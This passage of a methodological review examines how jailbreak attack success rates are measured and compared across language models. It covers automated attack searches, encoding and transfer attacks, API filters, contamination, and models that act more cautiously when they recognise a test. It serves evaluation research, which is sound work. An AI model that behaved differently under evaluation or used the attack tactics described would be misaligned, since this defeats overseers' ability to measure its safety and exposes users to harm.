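Wu and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and safety training may interact, and warn against treating the pattern as evidence of a threshold in model capacity. There are also reasons to doubt two of the peaks. The program that wrote the initial attacks was a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B, so its attacks may have worked unusually well on that model. The paper also lists a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but Google did not release Gemma 3 in that size. If the model was actually Gemma 2, the Gemma curve may compare different generations as well as different sizes.

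The shape of these curves also doesn't fit the hypothesis, which predicts that harm falls and then rises as developers add safeguards. In these curves, harm rises and then falls as models get larger. Model size doesn't measure the number of safeguards, but if it did, the curves would suggest that adding a few safeguards increases harm and adding more reduces it.

The direction of the trend also depends on the family and the attack. In Cisco's conversations, the largest GPT-5.4 model did worst, with an ASR of 24.68%, compared with 12.18% for Mini and 12.61% for Nano. In the Claude 4.5 family, the largest model did best, with an ASR of 11.16% for Opus, 12.97% for Sonnet and 13.53% for Haiku. The Claude differences are small enough to be due to chance. Cisco made about 466 attacks on each model, but in only about 97 conversations, and attacks in the same conversation aren't independent.

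Giskard found that larger models were generally safer on the Phare benchmark, except against attacks that hide a request in an encoding, which larger models are better at decoding. Averaging results from these attacks with results from others could produce a curve that falls and then rises with model size, depending on how many of each kind the test contained.

### Four generations of Gemma

Comparisons between generations can also show safety getting worse before it gets better. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested one model from each of the first four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models.

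Mitra used an automated search that builds a collection of attacks, keeping the best one found for each combination of strategy, encoding and kind of harm. In each of 200 rounds, the search alters and combines attacks from the collection and tries 50 new ones. Mitra then measured the share of attacks in the final collection that drew a harmful response. This attack success rate (ASR) therefore reflects how many different kinds of attack work after a long search, and is much higher than the chance that an ordinary harmful request succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B labeled each response for refusal, harm and relevance. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, with different random seeds.

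| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Accepts | Text | Text | Text and images | Text and images |
| Average ASR after the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average non-refusal rate | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| ASR on 400 requests without a search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

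The ASR rose by 14.7 percentage points from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and then fell by 21.3 points from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. All three runs on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate (32.9% to 35.2%) than any run on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) or Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). The difference between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 could easily be chance (p = 0.80).

Even this complete separation can't be statistically significant with three runs per model. Mitra used a permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the six runs into two groups of three would give a difference as large as the real one. There are 20 possible divisions. The real division and the one with the two groups swapped are equally extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. With four runs per model there would be 70 divisions, and complete separation would give a p-value of about 0.03.

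More runs would measure only how much the result varies between attack searches, not between training runs, because each generation has only one trained model. If Google had trained Gemma 3 again with a different seed, its ASR might have been several points higher or lower, as in the experiment by Fraser and colleagues.

### The November correction

Mitra corrected the paper in November 2026. The first version counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so the figures it called attack success rates were the non-refusal rates in the table. Many of those responses were on topic but harmless. In the corrected version, a response counts as a successful attack only if the judge labels it both non-refusing and harmful.

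The first version also reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which are impossible with three runs per model. The permutation test's code compared decimal numbers too strictly, so it failed to count some divisions that tied with the observed one. Mitra withdrew the claims of statistical significance and now describes the pattern as directional.

Gemma 3 remained the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least, but other findings changed a great deal. The ASR for copyright requests was 100% in every generation in the first version, but the corrected rates are between 15.7% and 34.3%. Mitra had also replayed the attacks found for each generation on the other three. These attacks avoided a refusal 14% to 52% of the time but drew a harmful response only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Far fewer weaknesses carry over between generations than the original figures suggested.

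The corrected ASRs still depend on a weak judge. Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, regrade 52 responses that had received high scores. Of the 46 responses labeled "harmful", the larger model gave 34 the same label, and the two judges' overall agreement on harm was low (kappa = 0.15). Much of the rise in Gemma 3 comes from misinformation, where the ASR went from 16.7% to 79.6%. If every category has equal weight, misinformation accounts for about nine of the 14.7 points. The larger judge confirmed the labels of six of the nine misinformation responses it regraded. An error rate like that wouldn't erase the rise if it were the same for both generations, but the sample is too small to show whether it was.

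The 400 plain requests in the last row of the table are probably better evidence that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2. About 45 succeeded on Gemma 3 and about 21 on Gemma 2. Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of roughly 0.003 for this difference, if the judge was equally accurate on both models. These requests show the same peak even though they come from HarmBench, a fixed benchmark, and the paper argues that fixed benchmarks would miss the non-monotonic pattern entirely.

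### Why a generation is not an intervention count

Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the number of parameters grew by a third and Google added support for images. The training data and methods presumably changed too, although Mitra had no access to the details. Mitra favors the explanation that the new architecture disrupted what safety training had taught the model about text. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the safest of the four, so image support can't be enough to cause the problem. Mitra adds that the results don't rule out a different mix of training data, a different method of safety training or greater ability as the cause.

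The paper doesn't report how many safety interventions each of the four models received. Google may have used more kinds of safety training for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2, or fewer, or the same kinds with different data. Each possibility is compatible with a higher ASR.

Even if each generation had exactly one more intervention than the last, the results would not fit the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the ASR should keep rising once the number of interventions passes the turning point. A turning point at Gemma 2 would explain the rise in Gemma 3, but Gemma 4 should then have had an even higher ASR, and it had the lowest of all.

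## Why comparisons between models mislead

Even if developers published the number of safety interventions on every model, a chart of that number against the attack success rate (ASR) could show a turning point that no intervention caused. The cause could instead be a confound, a factor that varies with the number of interventions and also affects measured safety. Models differ in many confounds at once, and some can also hide a real turning point.

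### Weak models that fail to do harm

A model produces a harmful response only if it complies with a harmful request and its answer is usable. Suppose a weak model with two interventions complies with 40% of harmful requests, but only 20% of its answers are usable. If the judge counts only usable answers, the model's attack success rate (ASR) is 8%. A stronger model with four interventions complies with only 15% of requests, but 90% of its answers are usable, so its ASR is 13.5%. The stronger model refuses far more often, yet a reader comparing only the ASRs would think its extra interventions did harm.

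Failure-First found that small models couldn't decode requests written in cipher, so they produced unrelated text. It also reported that medium-sized models were the most vulnerable, but later retracted part of this finding. Keyword grading had given a 70-billion-parameter model an attack success rate of 85.7% on attacks that exploit reasoning, but the rate fell to 4–17% when a language model did the grading.

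A model's inability to give meaningful answers can also raise its measured rate of unsafe answers. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model then answered many safety questions with a single character, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

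In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then measured its rank correlation with various safety scores. The correlation with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was 81.2%. A developer could therefore raise a model's TruthfulQA score just by making the model more capable and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

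For three kinds of jailbreak, the correlations between models' capability and their safety scores were between −28.4% and −42.8%. Ren and colleagues defined every score so that higher meant safer, which means more capable models tended to be easier to attack. With 26 models, only the strongest of these three correlations would be statistically significant.

A larger study found the opposite. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack 29 targets, in more than 600 attacker-target pairings. The highest ASR against each target fell as the target's capability rose, and fell sharply once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as consistent with *Safetywashing*, apparently because both papers report a negative correlation. But their correlation is between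 capability and attack success, while the one in *Safetywashing* is between capability and safety, so the results point in opposite directions. This may be because Ren and colleagues used attacks prepared on other models, while the attackers in the larger study revised their prompts in response to the target.

On a newer benchmark, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on harm, by 0.09 points. Capability can therefore raise or lower measured safety. If developers put more interventions on more capable models, differences in capability could create a turning point in one test and hide one in another.

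The best check is to compare each model with a "helpful-only" version that has no safety training. If the helpful-only version also gives few usable answers to harmful requests, the model's low ASR comes from a lack of capability. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, supports this comparison by measuring accuracy, refusals and writing quality separately. For proprietary models, usually only the developer can make the comparison, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish both sets of results.

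Evaluators should also check how useful the harmful answers are, because two models with the same attack success rate can differ in the harm they enable. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered unsafely and found that the reasoning models gave more helpful answers.

### Newer models and newer prompts

Newer models may have more interventions but also be tested on newer prompts. Suppose an evaluator tests models with up to three interventions on an old set of prompts, and a newer model with four on an updated set. If the updated prompts alone raise the attack success rate from 10% to 16%, the fourth intervention will appear to make the model less safe. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found that its modernized prompts were harder on average than the old ones, especially for models that were already more compliant.

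Newer models can also do worse on the same prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured jailbreak success rates of 2.3% on Claude 3 Haiku and 4.4% on the later Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same sampling settings (*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*). Among the GPT models, however, a version of the newer GPT-4.1 mini was the safest and a version of the older GPT-4o mini was the least safe.

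An evaluator can separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of a test's age by running old and new models on both old and new prompts. If every model's attack success rate (ASR) is higher on the new prompts, those prompts are stronger attacks. If the newer models have a higher ASR than the older ones on both sets, the difference lies in the models, though the number of interventions may not be the cause.

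### Filters that outsiders mistake for the model

Someone who tests a model through an API may be testing a filter without knowing it. When Failure-First sent 64 attacks to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the API blocked 18 before they reached the model. A researcher who missed the filter would count one too few interventions for that model.

How testers count blocked requests can change the result even more. In *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, Wedd sent 28 attacks to Qwen 3.5 and got 11 empty responses, which could have come from the model or from a filter. The keyword grader counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal words, giving an attack success rate of 46.4%. The rate drops to 7.1% if the empty responses count as refusals, or 11.8% (2 of 17) if the tester excludes them.

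Leaving out blocked requests can make a useful filter look harmful. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter. The filter blocks 55 of the 100, including five that would have succeeded, so the true attack success rate falls from 20% to 15%. But if the tester counts only the 45 attacks that reached the model, the rate is 15 out of 45, or 33%.

Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) left out blocked requests to credit only the models. This is reasonable for that purpose, and on the study's standard tests the exclusion affected only three requests to Kimi. But measuring whether a filter helps requires counting the requests it stops. Evaluators should therefore report blocked requests separately and give the attack success rate both with and without them.

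An evaluator can also check whether the system behind an API has changed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 500 selected prompts to each of 16 API endpoints and matched the responses to earlier records. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. A mismatch shows that behavior has changed, but not whether the developer added a filter or replaced the model.

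### Prompts the model has already seen

If a model's training data included the test prompts, the model may have learned to refuse those prompts without learning to refuse similar ones. This contamination creates a false turning point if the model with three interventions was trained on the test prompts and the model with four was not. It hides a real turning point if the models with the most safety training were also trained on the most test prompts.

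Wedd tried to measure this by comparing AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that has been public since 2023, with attacks kept in a private repository. Qwen3 8B complied with 9 of 59 public prompts (15.3%) and 59 of 60 private ones (98.3%). But the public prompts are short, direct requests, while the private ones are elaborate scenarios about robots, so part of the gap may be because the private attacks are harder.

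Wedd used another model, Nemotron 30B, to estimate how much harder the private attacks were. Nemotron's ASR was 33 points higher on them and Qwen's was 83 points higher, and Wedd attributed the extra 50 points to contamination. This assumes that the harder attacks would affect both models equally, which nobody has shown. The keyword grading is another weakness, and the paper gives two different ASRs for a third model on the private prompts, 88.1% and 56.7%.

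*Intent Laundering* (2026) offers broader evidence that public tests can mislead. Its attacks drew only on flaws in public safety datasets, such as unusual language, and succeeded at high rates on models of different sizes and ages from different developers. The paper concludes that safety training and developers' internal tests probably rely too much on similar cues. That reliance would make public tests misleading even if no model had memorized any of the prompts.

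A better check for contamination is to write new prompts after the models' training has ended and match them to the old ones in topic, length and directness. If a model does much worse on the new prompts than other models do, contamination becomes more likely.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may be more cautious than it is with ordinary users. If additional safety training makes models better at recognizing tests, the measured ASR could keep falling after the real one has started to rise. Recognizing a test may also make a model less cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance with harmful requests to models treating the test as a test of their capabilities. If only the models with the most interventions did this, the chart could show ASR starting to rise when the real one had not.

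Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for ways to detect unusual caution during a test. They used system prompts to tell models they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. They already knew from results on 171 models which harmful requests most models refuse and which they often answer. They flagged a model if its pattern of refusals was improbable, such as refusing difficult cases but complying with easy ones.

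The researchers set the first check to flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category, and 97% of runs in which a particular phrase triggered the caution, but only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious on every prompt. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of that last group, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of each type of run.

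The comparison with earlier results works only if the model was not already unusually cautious when the tester collected them. The experiment also used models instructed to be cautious, and a model that had learned on its own to recognize tests might be harder to catch.

### Attacks chosen for their success

Testers often keep the attacks that worked and reuse them. If those attacks worked against a heavily protected model, they can make that model look worse than one with hardly any protection. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks succeed against a model with two interventions and 50 succeed against a model with five. Of those 50, 30 also succeed against the first model. The results depend on which attacks the tester keeps:

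| Attacks in the test | ASR with two interventions | ASR with five interventions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30% | 5% |
| The 50 that beat the model with five | 60% | 100% |

Wedd used a selection like this to compare models of different sizes. All 28 attacks in the set had already succeeded against Gemma 3 27B, so its attack success rate was bound to be 100%. Wedd then described the relationship between size and safety as non-monotonic. The other models' results still differ, but Gemma's peak rate is not evidence of how size affects safety.

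Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the tester builds against the system under test, from transfer attacks, which the tester builds against another system. Testing one model with direct attacks and another with transfer attacks gives the first model a harder test. The tester should choose attacks before seeing any results, or give every model a set found by searching against the same outside model.

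A gap between models' safety scores can have several explanations, as in Ubicloud's study. On standard tests, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within 1.4 points of one another. An AI agent then invented about 60 attacks on each model, and their scores fell to 90.0, 58.1 and 50.2 respectively. Ubicloud suggests that safeguards around Claude account for its advantage, but didn't test this. Another possibility is that the standard tests had leaked into training data. The agent also started from each model's weakest results, so the models faced different attacks.

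Ordinary choices of prompts and judges can also change how models rank. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models with every combination of five prompt sets and five scoring methods. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but the rank of one model trained for finance varied across nine places. A turning point that depends on models in the middle of the ranking should appear with several combinations before readers trust it.

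### Safeguards added because a model is dangerous

Developers have a reason to put more safeguards on models that could do more damage, just as doctors prescribe more drugs to sicker patients. Suppose two safeguards cut one model's ASR from 20% to 10%, and four safeguards cut another's from 80% to 16%. The second model has more safeguards and a higher ASR, even though its safeguards reduced ASR by 64 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first model.

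The evidence that developers work this way is indirect, because none of the large comparisons include developers' reasons for adding safeguards. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models contained much more knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, with correlations above 80%. Anthropic's extra filters on Claude Fable also target cybersecurity and biology, where a capable model could do serious damage.

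Reverse causation can also make a safeguard look better than it is, because developers may add one in response to poor results. As with the prompts in the red-teaming contest, results that were poor partly by chance tend to improve later, even if the safeguard does nothing.

Dates can help reveal a misleading comparison. If a model was already easier to attack than another model before its developer added a safeguard, the safeguard can't have caused that weakness. A better method is to test the same model several times with the safeguard and several times without it.

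### Differences between developers

Developers use different training data, safety methods and filters, so the models being compared differ in much more than the number of interventions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the estimated cost of breaking four developers' models varied more than a hundredfold.

Failure-First reports that the developer accounted for 29.5% of the variation in attack success rate between models in its corpus, while the number of parameters accounted for about 2%. This comparison overstates the developer's importance, because sorting models into many small groups accounts for some variation even if the groups are random. The result for developers wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.290), and models from different developers had been tested on different prompts.

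One developer's model can also create a peak in attack success rate by itself. In Failure-First's *The Capability-Safety Transition Zone*, models with more than 200 billion parameters had the highest rate of any size group, at 41.7%, but 148 of the 156 results in that group came from one model, DeepSeek R1. An evaluator can test for this by leaving out one developer at a time and checking whether the pattern remains.

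Comparisons also depend on the mix of attacks. In Failure-First's *Provider Safety Fingerprints*, Anthropic had a lower overall attack success rate than Google (8.1% against 15.3%) but a higher rate for attacks spread over several messages (71.4% against 40.0%). These figures come from small samples, and the comparison included only one Anthropic model.

An invented example shows how differences between developers can produce a turning point. Developers A and B each have two models that differ only in one added intervention, and B's models are more capable:

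| Developer | Interventions | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% |
| A | 3 | 8% |
| B | 4 | 20% |
| B | 5 | 16% |

The added intervention lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 2 points for developer A and by 4 points for developer B. But if an evaluator plots all four models together without separating them by developer, the ASR falls until there are three interventions and then jumps to 20%. Going beyond three appears to make models less safe, even though both tested additions made a model safer. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

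### What statistical adjustment can do

Regression can correct part of this mistake. A straight line fitted to all four models rises by 3 points per intervention. If the evaluator gives each developer its own baseline, the line falls by 3 points per intervention instead, and B's baseline is 15 points higher than A's.

However, the adjusted result is not reliable evidence about the fourth intervention, because neither developer has both a model with three interventions and one with four. The ASR rises by 12 points from A's second model, which has three, to B's first, which has four. If B's models would be 15 points easier to attack than A's with the same number of interventions, the fourth lowers the ASR by 3 points, but if they would be only 5 points easier, it raises the ASR by 7. The regression depends on the assumption that every intervention has the same effect, and a turning point can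 exist only if that assumption is false.

An evaluator can adjust for capability, release date and prompts if someone has measured them and enough models are available. With only four models, an evaluator can't separate the effects of five confounds. The measurements may also be poor proxies for the factors that matter. Panfilov and colleagues used a test of general ability as a proxy for a target model's defenses, because developers don't publish how much computing power they spend on safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their ability, probably because their safety training was unusually heavy.

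Adjusting for too many variables is also a mistake. If a safeguard works by making the model refuse more often, evaluators who adjust for the refusal rate will remove the benefit they are trying to measure.

### Separating the model from the prompts

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, allows a more detailed adjustment. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so someone who answers hard questions isn't penalized for a lower score. Zhang, Patel and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks, treating a safe response as a correct answer. They sent 315 prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 model configurations ten times and collected 1.9 million responses.

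Their model gives the probability of a safe response as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | What it represents |
|---|---|
| θ | How robust the model is in English |
| δ | How much its robustness changes in another language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
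| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose α and θ, the model's underlying safety, are both 1 and every other parameter is 0. The model then responds safely 73% of the time. In a language with a γ of 0.5, and for a prompt with a τ of 0.3, the rate of safe responses falls to 55%, although θ hasn't changed. A simple attack success rate would mix all these effects together.

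The method revealed patterns that an average would hide. Contrary to earlier research, 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, including all 16 from Grok. For some prompts, a high τ exposed a translation error, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car". When given one safe and one unsafe response that it hadn't seen, the model gave the safe one a higher probability about 94% of the time.

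Training the method on four developers' models helped little in predicting how a fifth developer's models would respond. When the researchers left out all of one developer's models and then tried to predict their responses, the figure fell to 83%. That was below the 86% for a simple table of how often other models had responded safely to each prompt in each language.

A high θ also doesn't mean that a model has good judgment. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that one underlying factor explained most differences between models, but they set out to test only harmful requests, so θ doesn't measure over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested over-refusal and truthfulness, and they needed three factors. Models that were stricter with harmful requests tended to do worse on harmless ones.

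The equation has no term for the number of interventions. θ combines the effects of a model's safety training, its general ability and any filter behind the API. A researcher could try to explain θ by regressing it on the number of interventions, but developers rarely disclose that number.

Knowing how many interventions each model has still wouldn't be enough if each developer used the same number on all its models. Suppose all of developer A's models have three interventions and an average ASR of 9%, while all of developer B's have five and an average of 18%. The 9-point gap could mean that each extra intervention raises ASR by 4.5 points and the developers are otherwise equal. It could equally mean that B's models would have an ASR 15 points higher than A's with the same number of interventions, and that each extra intervention lowers it by 3 points. Both explanations fit the data exactly,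 so no statistical method can distinguish between them without further information.

Collecting more responses doesn't solve this. The estimates of θ were already very precise, with a correlation of 0.995 between two halves of the data. But the 61 configurations came from only 16 models by five developers, with most models run at several sampling settings. More responses from the same models would make each estimate of θ more precise without showing what caused its value. Running one of those models with a filter on and then off would be far more useful, because the developer, model and prompts would stay the same while the number of interventions changed.

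## Testing for a turning point

Even when only the interventions change, the measured attack success rate (ASR) can rise by chance, and a real rise isn't necessarily a turning point.

### Setting up the experiment

Before running any tests, the evaluator should write down the outcomes, the statistical test, the interventions, and the rule for counting the interventions. The choice of outcome alone can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues, who tested guard models on disguised requests, doubled the strength of a defense that paraphrases each request and takes a vote. The average success rate of 11 attacks fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 81% to 83%.

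The evaluator should use one model throughout, because the same intervention can have opposite effects on different models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defenses, one at a time, on six small open models. With one defense, a prompt called PriorityGoal, the share of unsafe questions that the model failed to refuse fell from 28.0% to 10.6% for Mistral 7B but rose from 7.5% to 25.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

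The best arrangement is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the interventions. Two interventions have four combinations (neither, A, B and both), and four have 16. A ladder adds interventions in a single order, so the third step always adds the same one. In a factorial design with four interventions, each one appears in three of the six pairs and three of the four triples. The average ASR of the triples minus the average ASR of the pairs equals the average effect of adding a third intervention, across all 12 ways of doing so.

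The reasoning setting should be the same for every combination, which is easy to overlook. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When reasoning was turned off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

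Fixed attack prompts should be worded identically for every combination of interventions. For adapted attacks, the attacker should start from the same harmful requests and build new prompts for each combination on an equal budget. If the attacker adapts only to the system with two interventions, the system with three may look safer than it is.

Testing an intervention that involves training requires several training runs as well as several sampling seeds. Meng and colleagues averaged each ASR over three sampling seeds, but these show only how much one trained model's answers vary, and a second training run could produce a model that behaves differently.

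Kaplan recommends two checks on the test. In a null test, the evaluator compares two sets of responses from the same system, which should show no difference beyond chance. The evaluator also tests a system with a known amount of harm deliberately added. If the test can't detect that harm, its failure to find a turning point is weak evidence that none exists.

### Measuring an interaction

Suppose a factorial test of two interventions gives these results:

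| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40% | 30% |
| With A | 25% | 28% |

Alone, A lowers the ASR by 15 points and B lowers it by 10. Added together, those effects would bring the ASR down to 15%, but the measured rate with both is 28%. The interaction, which is the gap between the two, is

(28 − 25) − (30 − 40) = 3 + 10 = 13 percentage points

B therefore helps alone but does harm when added to A.

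Even so, the four results don't give a single turning point, because the pattern depends on which intervention is added first. If A is added first, the results go from 40% to 25% and then up to 28% when B is added, which looks like a turning point at one intervention. If B is added first, they fall at both steps, from 40% to 30% to 28%.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses "interaction" differently, to mean the change in the rate of safe responses when examples are added to a given system prompt. By that definition, the interaction here would be a change of 3 points, which is only the effect of B when A is present. Calculating the 13 points also requires the results for B alone and for neither.

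The size of an interaction depends on the scale too. In relative terms, A cuts the ASR by 37.5% and B by 25%. If each kept its relative effect when combined, the ASR with both would be 18.75%, so the excess would be about 9 points instead of 13. The ASR rises from 25% to 28% on either scale, so evaluators should publish all four rates.

### How often chance bends a flat curve

Suppose six levels of intervention all have the same true attack success rate. If no measured rates tie, all 6! = 720 orders are equally likely, and the rate falls at every step in only one of them. An evaluator would therefore see at least one rise 719 times out of 720, even though the interventions don't change the true rate.

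Requiring the measured rates to fall and then rise, with no other changes of direction, is a stricter test but still not enough. Of the 720 orders, 30 (one in 24) have that shape. If the evaluator draws a separate curve for each of five independent kinds of attack, the chance that at least one curve has that shape is about 19%.

Apparent rises are also common when every intervention helps. With 30 responses per level, a true fall from 30% to 25% would appear as a rise more than a quarter of the time.

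### How many responses are enough

The number of independent trials needed in each arm to tell two rates apart, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 trials per arm. For 20% and 25%, it gives about 1,090.

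If the true rates are 20% and 30% and each arm has 30 trials, the standard error of the difference is √(0.37 ÷ 30), or about 11 percentage points. That is larger than the 10-point difference itself, so the test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Failure-First's Report 174 had 30 runs for each version of the system prompt, and even its largest difference, a 20-point fall, had a p-value of 0.19.

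In the example with A and B, detecting the 13-point interaction would take about 390 trials for each of the four combinations. Detecting the 3-point rise from adding B to A would take about 3,400 trials per arm. An experiment could therefore find a clear interaction without establishing that B does any harm.

The evaluator needs fewer requests if every arm gets the same ones, because some requests are more likely to be answered than others, whichever interventions are in place. Under the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a correlation of 0.5 between the two arms' results halves the variance of the difference, so the evaluator would need about 145 requests instead of 290.

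Repeating a request is much less useful than adding a new one. If 30 requests get ten responses each, and responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 responses contain about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). In an example from Miller, where requests are spread evenly in difficulty, getting two responses per request instead of one cuts the variance by a third, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

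Treating related responses as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. Kaplan cites a finding that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. In Kaplan's own experiment, six paraphrases of a question counted as one independent unit.

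The simplest remedy is to group responses by request when calculating standard errors. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, a mixed model, which also estimates how difficult each request is and how much each source of variation contributes.

The evaluator must also allow for the number of tests. Six levels have five steps between them, so testing five kinds of attack takes 25 comparisons. If no intervention had any effect, a 5% threshold would produce 1.25 false positives on average. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 25, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 24 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The software package *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison between models, so that evaluators can't correct only for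 the ones they choose to report.

### Why a significant curve may not turn

Researchers often look for a U-shape by fitting a quadratic curve, which has the form

ASR = a + bN + cN²

where N is the number of interventions. If c is positive and significantly different from zero, the curve bends upward. But a curve can bend without turning, as it does when each intervention helps less than the one before.

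Suppose each intervention halves the ASR. The best-fitting quadratic still turns upward:

| Interventions | True ASR | ASR on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 38.4% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 2.5% |

The fitted curve has a turning point at about 4.1 interventions, although the fifth intervention halves the ASR like all the others. A quadratic can't level off, so after following the steep early fall it has to come back up.

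*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) proposes a stricter test. The slope of the fitted curve, b + 2cN, must be significantly negative at the lowest N in the data and significantly positive at the highest. (One sentence in the paper says "either", but the formula requires both.) If each one-sided test uses a 5% threshold, this is equivalent to requiring the 90% confidence interval for the turning point, −b ÷ 2c, to lie entirely within the tested range.

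One example is an inverted U between national income and inequality. The squared term had an absolute t-value of 2.89, which is strong evidence that the relationship curves. The slope at the high-income end had a t-value of only 1.85 (p = 0.033), so the evidence that inequality falls at high incomes was considerably weaker.

This test can mislead because it assumes the relationship is quadratic. In the halving example, the fitted curve rises by almost 4 points per intervention at its right-hand end. With enough responses, both slopes would be significant and the test would indicate a turning point that doesn't exist. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) makes this objection and proposes fitting two straight lines, one for low values and one for high. The evidence supports a U-shape only if the first line falls, the second rises and both slopes are significant. In the halving example, the second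 line falls wherever the data are split.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) reanalyzed a survey that had linked moderate use of AI to the greatest creativity at work. The quadratic term was significant, but the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81. A steep rise in creativity among the lightest users had bent the fitted curve down among heavy users, and this apparent decline disappeared when Simonsohn excluded the lightest users.

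*Calibrating p-values in ‘flexible’ piecewise regression models* (2014) warns that choosing where the lines split by trying every possible point and keeping the best fit increases false positives. Simonsohn's software, *twolines*, instead uses a set procedure that fits a smooth curve, finds the lowest point away from the ends, and then adjusts the split to strengthen whichever line has weaker evidence.

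Simonsohn also recommends robust standard errors, which allow the noise to vary along the curve, after a reader found a case with about 20% false positives. Attack success rates need this adjustment because their variance depends on the rate itself. A single response has a variance of 0.24 when the true rate is 40%, about five times the variance when it is 5%.

### Failure-First's $54 experiment

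Failure-First proposes testing the polypharmacy hypothesis on Llama 3 with six levels of intervention and five kinds of attack. Each combination of level and attack would be run 30 times, for a total of 900 runs at about six cents each. The first level is the base model, and each later level adds one intervention to the level before it: supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF, a safety system prompt, format instructions and an output classifier.

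The planned analysis is a sign test, which counts how many of the five adjacent steps go up and how many go down. Even if all five go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach significance at the usual 5% level.

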